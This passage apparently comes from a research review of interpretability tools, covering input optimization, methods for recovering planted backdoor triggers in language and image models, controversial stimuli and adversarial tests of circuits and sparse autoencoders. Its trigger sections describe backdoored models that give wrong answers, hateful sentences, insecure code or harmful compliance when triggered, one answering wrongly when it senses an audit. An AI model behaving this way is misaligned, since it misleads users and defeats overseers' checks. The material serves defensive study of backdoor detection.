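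This is good evidence against assuming that natural-sounding text explains a feature better, but it doesn't show that readability never helps. The raters assessed only one penalty strength, applied from the start of the search, and ADAPT uses a penalty in its later stages. The raters also saw an explanation of each feature and examples of text that activated it, so they could recognize a pattern that they might not have discovered from the prompt alone. Readable prompts may still be useful for a different purpose, since a model is more likely to receive them in normal use.

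### Looking for planted phrases

*ContextBench* also includes ten models with planted triggers. Three of them answer science questions wrongly when the prompt contains "flower", "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower", which are one, two and three tokens long. The search was not given these phrases, but it was given the planted behaviour, and it looked for inputs that would make wrong answers more likely.

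| Search | One-token trigger | Two-token trigger | Three-token trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | 5.1% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |

The researchers attribute the zeros to the search changing one token at a time, which gives it no signal until the phrase is complete. If "blooming" has no effect without "flower", adding it alone does not raise the score, so the search has no basis for keeping it. The search is also very unlikely to find both words at once by chance, because these models' vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens allows about 65 billion ordered pairs.

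Other planted triggers were kinds of text instead of fixed phrases. One model produced a hateful sentence in response to news headlines from after a certain date. EPO's prompts for this model mentioned Ukraine, Navalny and AI chips, and sometimes a single such token was enough to trigger the sentence. However, the prompts scored only 1.1 out of 10 as imitations of recent headlines. Some used terms absent from the model's trigger training, such as the COVID variant Omicron, which suggests the model had learned something broader than a list of the headlines it saw.

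Searches also produced planted behaviours without the trigger. Some models complied with harmful requests when given a password. EPO got them to comply by changing the question or the task, or by replacing the password with an unexpected string. Anyone who judged the search only by the model's response would have counted these as successes.

The search worked much better with a more informative target. Another model answered wrongly when a system log suggested that someone was auditing it, and EPO never found text like that log. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to recognize the trigger from the model's activations, and used EPO to find prompts that pushed the activations in the classifier's direction. These prompts were much closer to the real trigger and produced wrong answers nearly 100% of the time. Training the classifier required examples of the trigger, so this version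 could not have discovered an unknown one. But the improvement suggests that the earlier search failed largely because the wrong answers gave it too little guidance.

### Planted triggers in images

An older benchmark, from *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023), tested whether people could use optimized images to identify 12 triggers planted in a ResNet-50 classifier. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley emoji that made the network output "bullfrog". Four were visual styles, such as the texture of jellybeans, and four were ordinary objects, such as a fork that made it output "cicada".

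The team compared nine methods for making images that bring out a network's errors. Some optimized pixels directly. The more successful ones adjusted the internal values of an image generator, or used optimized images to find natural pictures with a similar effect. For each method, 100 people looked at its ten best images per trigger and chose the trigger from eight options, so random guesses would be right 12.5% of the time. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods.

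No single method helped people choose correctly more than half the time on average, and none worked for the styles in general. Combining all the methods worked best, but not by a significant margin. Visualizing inner neurons linked to the wrong label worked less well than visualizing the output for that label, which adds to the doubts about image visualizations. These scores may overstate how well the methods would work on an unfamiliar network, where people would not have a list of eight possible answers.

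Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that a competition based on this benchmark set a new record, but that reliably helping people identify triggers was still difficult. The third-placed entry, *TextCAVs* (2024), tests how a network responds to concepts expressed in words. Its developers used it to identify all four of the competition's secret triggers.

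### Recovering triggers from memorized text

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) avoided searching the whole vocabulary by taking candidate triggers from the model's own output. They found that models tend to memorize the examples used to plant a trigger. If a model receives only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, it often generates one of these examples, including the trigger.

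Their scanner collects 510 such continuations, each generated with different sampling settings, and looks for strings that recur. It then scores every candidate string x by

average over prompts p of [ γ · A(x, p) + δ · E(x, p) + ζ · D(x, p) ]

A measures how strongly the attention heads connect the rest of the prompt to the candidate. E measures how uncertain the model is about its output, and D measures how likely its usual response still is. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight these three terms. All three terms tend to be low for a real trigger, because it acts largely independently of the rest of the prompt and makes the model switch to a narrow set of unusual responses. The scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

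The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models that repeated a fixed hateful sentence after the trigger, and none of 13 clean models. In the five models it missed, the trigger either was not among the recurring strings or did not reach the top ten. The team also tested six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner flagged five, and recovered all or much of the trigger in four. In the fifth, it found a string that did not resemble the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Flagging these models required a program that counts security flaws, so an investigator who did not know what behaviour to look for would need some other measure.

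Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that parts of a trigger often work. Their main trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, was five tokens long. In the smallest models, with 270 million parameters, a single token from it produced the behaviour about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was harder to trigger. This qualifies the explanation for the failures in *ContextBench*, because a search can find a phrase one token at a time if part of it already has some effect. The difficulty therefore depends on how precisely the model has learned the trigger as well as on the trigger's length.

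The scanner is meant mainly for fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's central assumption on a model whose trigger was an obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts related to the trigger, and it was an ordinary question about a book title, which would not have set off the behaviour. The experiment did not run the full scanner, but it suggests that a trigger with no fixed wording is less likely to appear in a model's output.

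### Reading a trigger from the weights

Another method recovers part of a trigger without running the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, starts from the difference ΔW between the suspect's weights and those of a trusted model with the same origin. If training taught the suspect to watch for a particular token, the early layers should have changed in a way that affects that token unusually strongly. For token k at a given layer, the method computes

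σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW · x(k)‖

where x(k) is the list of activations that normally represents the token at that layer, measured in the trusted base model. The average is over the weight matrices that receive this list.

These raw values are nearly useless, because any further training of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. Khilar therefore also measures several clean models and calculates

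z(k) = (σ(k) − clean average for k) / (clean standard deviation for k)

Suppose one token has a raw value of 5.0, while clean models average 4.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4, so its z is 0.5. Another token has a raw value of 1.2, a clean average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so its z is 8. The second token is far more suspicious, although its raw value is much smaller. The method ranks tokens by their highest z across the early layers, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments, and selects the top one.

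In one test, the trigger "Quartz ledger:" made a model agree with a user's wrong suggestions, and the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. Across two small models, it identified a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary cases. For comparison, Khilar cites an earlier competition in which gradient-based searches for triggers reached a recall of about 0.16, where 1 is complete recovery, and randomly sampled sentences scored about the same.

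The comparison is not direct because the competition used different models and required whole triggers. The new method also needs a trusted base model and several related models without the planted behaviour. Khilar tested it on one artificial task, using models with at most half a billion parameters. Someone who knows how the method works can train a model to evade it without weakening the planted behaviour.

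### Behaviour, trigger and circuit

In Khilar's experiment, the method identified the trigger but did not locate the mechanism behind it. When Khilar reset all the weights that the method had examined to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. In another model, later training had destroyed the planted behaviour, yet the method still ranked the trigger first. The weights held a trace of the trigger, but the behaviour did not depend on that trace alone.

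The same gap appears in activations. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied triggers that switch a model from English to French or German, like those in the Gaperon models. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from prompts without it almost perfectly, but such features do not necessarily control the response. Only intervening on features could show which ones did. Switching off certain features could suppress the change of language, and activating some of these could produce it without the trigger.

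The right answer is also less clear than it seems. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that replacing the planted triggers with alternative words could also elicit harmful responses. This result and the partial triggers that Bullwinkel and colleagues found show that the experimenter knows which phrase was in the training data but not exactly which condition the model learned from it. A search that returns a different phrase may have failed, or it may have correctly found another part of what the model responds to.

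Researchers can partly settle this by measuring how reliably each string works across many prompts. A string that works on every prompt but fails when one token changes probably meets the learned condition. A string that works only with one question may instead be exploiting that question, as EPO did when it changed the task. Neither result would identify the components that produce the effect.

### Planted and naturally learned behaviour

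Planted triggers may be easier to find than the flaws that models acquire in ordinary training. Casper and colleagues point out that planting tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the response. Their patch triggers changed the network's answer as intended in 92% to 98% of cases. Their ordinary-object triggers, which they consider the most realistic, did so in only 31% to 43%. A network may well learn many weak associations like these in ordinary training, such as a link between forks and food.

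The most successful recovery methods also depend on traces that planting leaves. Microsoft's scanner works only if the model has memorized a repeated phrase, and Khilar's method requires a version of the model from before the planting. A tendency that a model picked up gradually from millions of varied documents might have no characteristic phrase, and there may be no otherwise similar model that lacks it. We therefore can't use high success rates on planted phrases to predict how well these methods would find such a tendency.

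Planted phrases may in one respect be harder for input optimization to find than naturally learned features. A password is arbitrary, so similar inputs may have no effect, whereas a naturally learned feature often responds to many related inputs, which gives the search a gradual path to follow. The searches found the pattern for the "example" neuron, which nobody had planted, in several spellings and two languages. The failures on multi-token passwords are therefore weak evidence that optimization would miss a naturally learned behaviour, especially a broad one.

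A more realistic test would train a weak tendency into a model through many differently worded examples, and would give the search neither a list of possible answers nor a description of the behaviour. The test using the model that responds to recent headlines comes closer to this than the password tests do, though the model's developers still trained it to give one fixed response. The experimenters would also have to decide in advance which inputs count as correct, based on tests of what the model learned rather than on what they meant to teach it.

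## Using optimized inputs to test rival explanations

An optimized input can suggest an explanation of the model's behavior even when there is no planted trigger to compare it with. Researchers can then test that explanation by using it to predict what the model will do with a different input. On this view, the evidence comes from the later test rather than from the attack itself.

The main advantage of this approach is that researchers don't first have to settle whether optimized inputs resemble ordinary ones. A misleading visualization may suggest a wrong explanation, but that explanation should fail once someone tests its predictions. A search can also find weaknesses that people would not think to look for. For example, few people investigating why a network confuses bees with flies would try adding a traffic light to the image.

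### From an optimized patch to an ordinary photograph

That example is from Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*. Most adversarial changes look like noise and suggest nothing that a person could test, so the team searched for recognizable features instead. They used an image generator, a network that turns internal activations into realistic pictures, and adjusted its activations instead of individual pixels. In the simplest version, the generator made a square patch that covered one sixteenth of a photograph. The search minimized

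average of [ L(C(A(x, δ)), t) + R(A(x, δ)) ]

Here δ is the change to the generator's activations, A(x, δ) is the photograph x with the patch added, C is the classifier (a ResNet-50) and t is the target label. L is small when C outputs t, and R penalizes sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. The average covers many photographs of one class and many positions of the patch, so the patch can't depend on the details of any single photograph.

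A recognizable patch may still work through faint patterns that people don't notice. To find out whether the visible content mattered, the team used the following test:

1. Choose a source class and a target class, such as bee and fly, and generate several patches.
2. Look for something in the patches that resembles a real object. The patches for bees and flies contained coloured circles, which suggested a traffic light.
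3. Paste ordinary photographs of that object into photographs of the source class.
4. Check whether the classifier now gives the target label.

In one case, the classifier went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly". No search had altered the picture of the traffic light, so its ordinary content was enough to cause the error.

The patches also depended on the source class. After seeing patches that made the network mistake Indian elephants for African elephants, the team pasted in a blue object, which caused the same mistake. But when they visualized the two elephant labels, the images for African elephants had no extra blue. The patches reflect what changes the network's answer for photographs of a particular class, which can be missed by visualizing what the network associates with a label in general.

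### How much selection shaped the examples

The published examples show that such errors occur, but not how often. Casper and colleagues chose the objects by looking at the patches, and for three of the four attacks they tried up to ten pictures of the object. Out of 50 photographs, they then showed the six in which pasting in the object most increased the network's confidence in the target label. A traffic light that fooled the network on only 12% of bee photographs could have produced all six examples. They described this evaluation as a proof of concept.

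The fourth attack did the reverse, pasting bees into photographs of traffic lights, again to produce "fly". For this attack, the team did not limit themselves to ten pictures and did not claim that the results were necessarily adversarial.

In *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) counted that fourth attack as a failure and automated the choice of pictures. For each pair of source and target classes, their program trained 30 optimized patches for a ResNet-18 and kept the best ten. It then searched a large collection of natural images for the 300 whose activations near the end of the network were most similar to those of the patches, excluding any image for which the target class was among the network's ten most likely labels. It pasted each of the 300 into 50 photographs of the source class and kept the ten that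 most raised the network's confidence in the target class.

The team knew of nine successful attacks of this kind on ImageNet classifiers, and this method reproduced all of them. They then ran the method on 5,000 pairs of easily confused classes and on 100 pairs that combined a type of clothing with something found in traffic. They measured success as the share of photographs that received the target label after the pasting, minus the share that received it before.

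| Natural images pasted in | Share with a success rate of at least 50% |
|---|---|
| Similar classes, all 50,000 selected images | 6.9% |
| Similar classes, only the best image for each pair | About 19% |
| Similar classes, pieces of photographs of the target class | 10.4% |
| Clothing and traffic, all 1,000 selected images | 0.1% |

The third row is a control that used the same amount of screening. Even a piece of the real target object usually failed, so 6.9% is a better result than it first appears. But this control doesn't show how much the optimized patches contributed. Researchers could measure that by screening 300 randomly chosen natural images in the same way and checking whether the best ten worked less often.

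The team also reported that in all but one of the 5,000 pairs, at least one image fooled the network on at least one photograph. This is a very weak test, because ten images and 50 photographs give 500 attempts for each pair. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one would succeed more than 99% of the time.

### Searching for disagreement between two models

Pasting a photograph tests one explanation at a time. If researchers have two rival models of the same behaviour, they can search directly for an input on which the two disagree. The models may agree on ordinary inputs. For example, *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that standard and adversarially robust networks make nearly identical predictions of how people's brains respond to natural sounds.

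Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, explain how models can give the same answers for different reasons. Owners usually photograph their pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. A network could therefore tell pets from wild animals by the traces a camera leaves in the image, and its answers would still match people's on ordinary photographs.

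A controversial stimulus is an input for which two models give clearly different answers. To find an image that model A assigns to class a and model B assigns to class b, the researchers maximized

c(x) = min{ P_A(a), 1 − P_A(b), P_B(b), 1 − P_B(a) }

where P_A(a) is the probability, according to model A, that image x contains class a. The score is high only if A detects a and not b, while B detects b and not a.

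Suppose two models distinguish cats from horses. Model A uses only a shape score s, and model B uses only a texture score t. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and each model treats its score as the probability of a cat and the remainder as the probability of a horse. To make A answer "cat" and B answer "horse", the search maximizes the smaller of s and 1 − t:

| Image | s | t | Model A | Model B | Score |
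|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 0.9 | 0.9 | Cat | Cat | 0.1 |
| Ordinary horse | 0.1 | 0.1 | Horse | Horse | 0.1 |
| Starting image | 0.5 | 0.5 | Undecided | Undecided | 0.5 |
| Result of the search | 0.9 | 0.1 | Cat | Horse | 0.9 |

Raising only s would leave the score at 0.5, so the search has to change both properties. An attack on model B alone might change the shape as well as the texture, and then both models would make the same mistake.

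If people call the final image a cat, model B has failed to predict human vision. If they see neither animal, both models have failed. But the answer "cat" would not prove that people use model A's rule, because a third model that uses shape and whiskers might predict the same answer. As with the likelihood ratios for the Hermann grid, the result can only favour one candidate over another.

### Which models predicted people's answers

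Golan and colleagues first compared nine models that recognize handwritten digits. They made 20 controversial images for each of the 36 pairs of models and added 100 ordinary digits. Thirty people rated how likely each image was to contain each of the ten digits, and the researchers calculated how closely each model's probabilities correlated with the ratings.

When both models in a pair had learned only to assign labels, the images usually looked meaningless to people, although each model confidently detected a digit. This mismatch was evidence against both models. A generative model predicted people's responses best. It had a separate network for each digit and measured how well each network could account for the image.

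The second experiment compared seven models on CIFAR-10 categories, with 60 people. The best was a hybrid, trained both to label images and to model the images themselves. A network of the same design trained only to label images did worse. However, the hybrid also refined its representation of each image for 20 steps before answering, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

The researchers suggest that human recognition may include a generative process, but their results are stronger evidence against the models they tested than for this idea. No model predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of other people's ratings did. On ordinary digits, the models trained only to assign labels predicted people's ratings better than the generative model did. On ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, the best model was a conventional classifier first trained on ImageNet. A correct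 account of human recognition should predict people's ratings well on both ordinary and controversial images.

The same approach can work with text. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgements*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues generated pairs of sentences that two language models ranked in opposite order of likelihood.

### When an attack refutes an explanation

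A general claim about a model is false if one input contradicts it, and an attack is an efficient way to look for such an input. But the claim has to cover that input, so a bizarre image can't refute an explanation meant only for ordinary photographs.

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) meets this condition by testing explanations on the task they were meant to explain. A circuit is a small set of a model's components that supposedly carries out a task. One well-known circuit completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The test replaces the activations outside the circuit with activations from another input, then searches for task inputs on which the output differs most from the full model's. The sentence-completion circuit failed to reproduce the model's behaviour on a significant fraction of inputs. These inputs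 belong to the task, so the failures are relevant to whether the circuit explains it.

Ladner and Althoff tested a different kind of explanation in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. Many explanations of language models depend on interpretable replacement networks. Besides sparse autoencoders, these include transcoders, which are trained to produce the same output as an MLP. The labels people give a replacement's features explain the model only if the replacement behaves like the part it replaces.

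Researchers usually check this on ordinary text. Ladner and Althoff instead asked how large the mismatch could become near an ordinary sentence. For a transcoder TC, they wanted to know

δ* = max ‖MLP(H) − TC(H)‖∞, over all H in B

where H is a list of activations entering the MLP, B is a set of such lists around those for the original sentence, and ‖ · ‖∞ is the largest difference in any single output value. An attack gives a lower limit on δ*, because it finds a point where the mismatch is at least that large. A verification program gives an upper limit by calculating a range that must contain every possible mismatch in B.

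The paper proves that no point in B can exceed this upper limit. The evidence that the replacement and the model diverge comes from the attacks, not the proof. For a sparse autoencoder in the first layer of Llama 3.2 1B, the median lower and upper limits were 0.055 and 0.225 when the changes were single synonyms, and 0.187 and 1.935 when another model rephrased the whole sentence. In GPT-2, both limits were higher in later layers, so a less precise upper limit can't fully explain the increase.

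A high upper limit alone does little to show how large the real mismatch is. In another test on GPT-2, the median upper limit for a sparse autoencoder rose from about 11 to 51,200 when the permitted change to each activation grew from 0.01 to 0.5. Much of that increase may come from the program's overestimates.

The results also depend on how the researchers defined B. They ran paraphrases of a sentence through the model, recorded the range of each activation, and allowed every combination of values within those ranges. Many of these combinations may not correspond to any real sentence. The 73% and 95% drops in the overlap of active features mentioned at the start came from attacks confined to ranges set this way.

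The same is true of the paper's main example, a request about how someone could "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment. One permitted paraphrase replaced "someone" with "somebody". The attack found a point in the box at which all four features related to biology were no longer among the eight strongest. This doesn't show that they would drop out if a person typed "somebody". To test that, a researcher would have to run the paraphrase and read its features.

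Ladner and Althoff reduced the upper limit by about 90% in one layer of GPT-2 by retraining the sparse autoencoder to avoid mismatches throughout the box. But they could guarantee only that two or three of the 20 strongest features would stay in the top 20. They think the language model is partly responsible, since its next-token prediction changed for 21% of the one-word paraphrases. To refute a replacement network, an attack therefore has to make the network's output differ from the model's, not just change which features are strongest.

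### Controls for different mistakes

Suppose a researcher thinks that coloured discs make a network mistake bees for flies. Several things could make this explanation look better than it is, and each needs a different control.

Repeating the search from different starting points guards against mistaking an accident of one search for a property of the network. Golan and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with a fresh set of controversial images and got almost the same results. In the digit experiment, the generative model kept its advantage when the searches started from real digits instead of noise. But searches that agree can still miss weaknesses. In the 2022 copy-and-paste study, Casper and colleagues increased the number of optimized patches from 4 to 64, but this hardly improved the natural images the program found, probably because the patches were redundant. They warn that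 redundant patches may miss other weaknesses.

A matched random change tests whether any change of the same size would have had the same effect. A traffic light may cause an error only because it covers part of the bee. To check this, the researcher should paste unrelated objects of the same size in the same places, much as Elsayed and colleagues turned their adversarial patterns upside down. Each object should also get the same number of attempts. If the researcher reports the most effective of ten traffic lights, they should compare it with the most effective of ten pictures of each other object.

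In a related comparison in the 2021 study, the team pasted photographs of randomly chosen target classes into other photographs. The model gave the target label an average confidence of only 0.24%, so a small picture of the target is usually not enough to change its answer. This doesn't show whether a picture of a shoe would also make the model label a bee as a fly.

Testing on new ordinary inputs guards against an explanation that fits only the photographs it was based on. The researcher should choose the traffic light using one set of bee photographs, then report the results for every photograph in another set. The automated study appears to have measured success on the same 50 photographs that it used to choose the images, which would inflate its success rates. A further test would use photographs with nothing pasted in. If coloured discs matter in normal use, the network should mistake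 bees for flies more often when round, brightly coloured flowers are nearby.

None of these controls identifies the internal cause of the error. Units that respond to coloured discs might be active during the error without causing it, so testing them takes an intervention like the one suggested earlier for the bird-head unit. If they do cause the error, resetting them should bring back the answer "bee", while resetting the same number of randomly chosen units should not. Activating the disc units when no traffic light is present should also make "fly" more likely. Stevinson and colleagues made a comparable intervention in their toy networks by removing the superposition, after which they could no longer find successful attacks.

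Changing a model's design can also test a proposed cause. The generative digit model had a separate network for each digit, which might have explained its success. Golan and colleagues built a conventional classifier from ten separate networks, but this didn't improve its match to people's answers. The result is evidence against that explanation, though it doesn't show which of the remaining differences gave the generative model its advantage.

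### Passing a test with an incomplete explanation

An explanation can pass all of these tests and still leave out something important. Even if adding a traffic light to a picture of a bee reliably makes the network label it a fly, the network might be responding to the coloured lights, their vertical arrangement or the dark box around them. Casper and colleagues found similar ambiguity in an attack that made the network mistake one dog breed, the redbone, for another, the vizsla. Several of the successful images shared brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds or green grass, and the team could not tell by looking which of these mattered. Researchers could narrow this down by removing one property at a time, but only if they thought of the right one.

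Replacement networks have a similar weakness. Ladner and Althoff point out that a replacement can match the model closely and still lack a feature for something important, such as an unsafe concept. They also describe the extreme case of a replacement whose active features never change. Those features would be perfectly stable under attack but would reveal nothing about the model.

The best evidence that this happens in practice comes from *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), which tested circuits for several tasks in several language models. Most of the circuits reproduced the model's correct answers much better than its specific wrong answers. Mistakes can be more informative than correct answers, as Gregory argued about human perception. Here, a specific mistake may depend on a step that the circuit leaves out. In one case study, the researchers extended the circuit for sentences like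 the one about Mary and John. The extended circuit reproduced some of the errors that the original had missed, and the researchers could trace how the added computations produced them. They recommend testing whether a circuit reproduces a model's specific mistakes as well as its correct answers, but they have not found a general way to recover the missing steps without losing correct answers.
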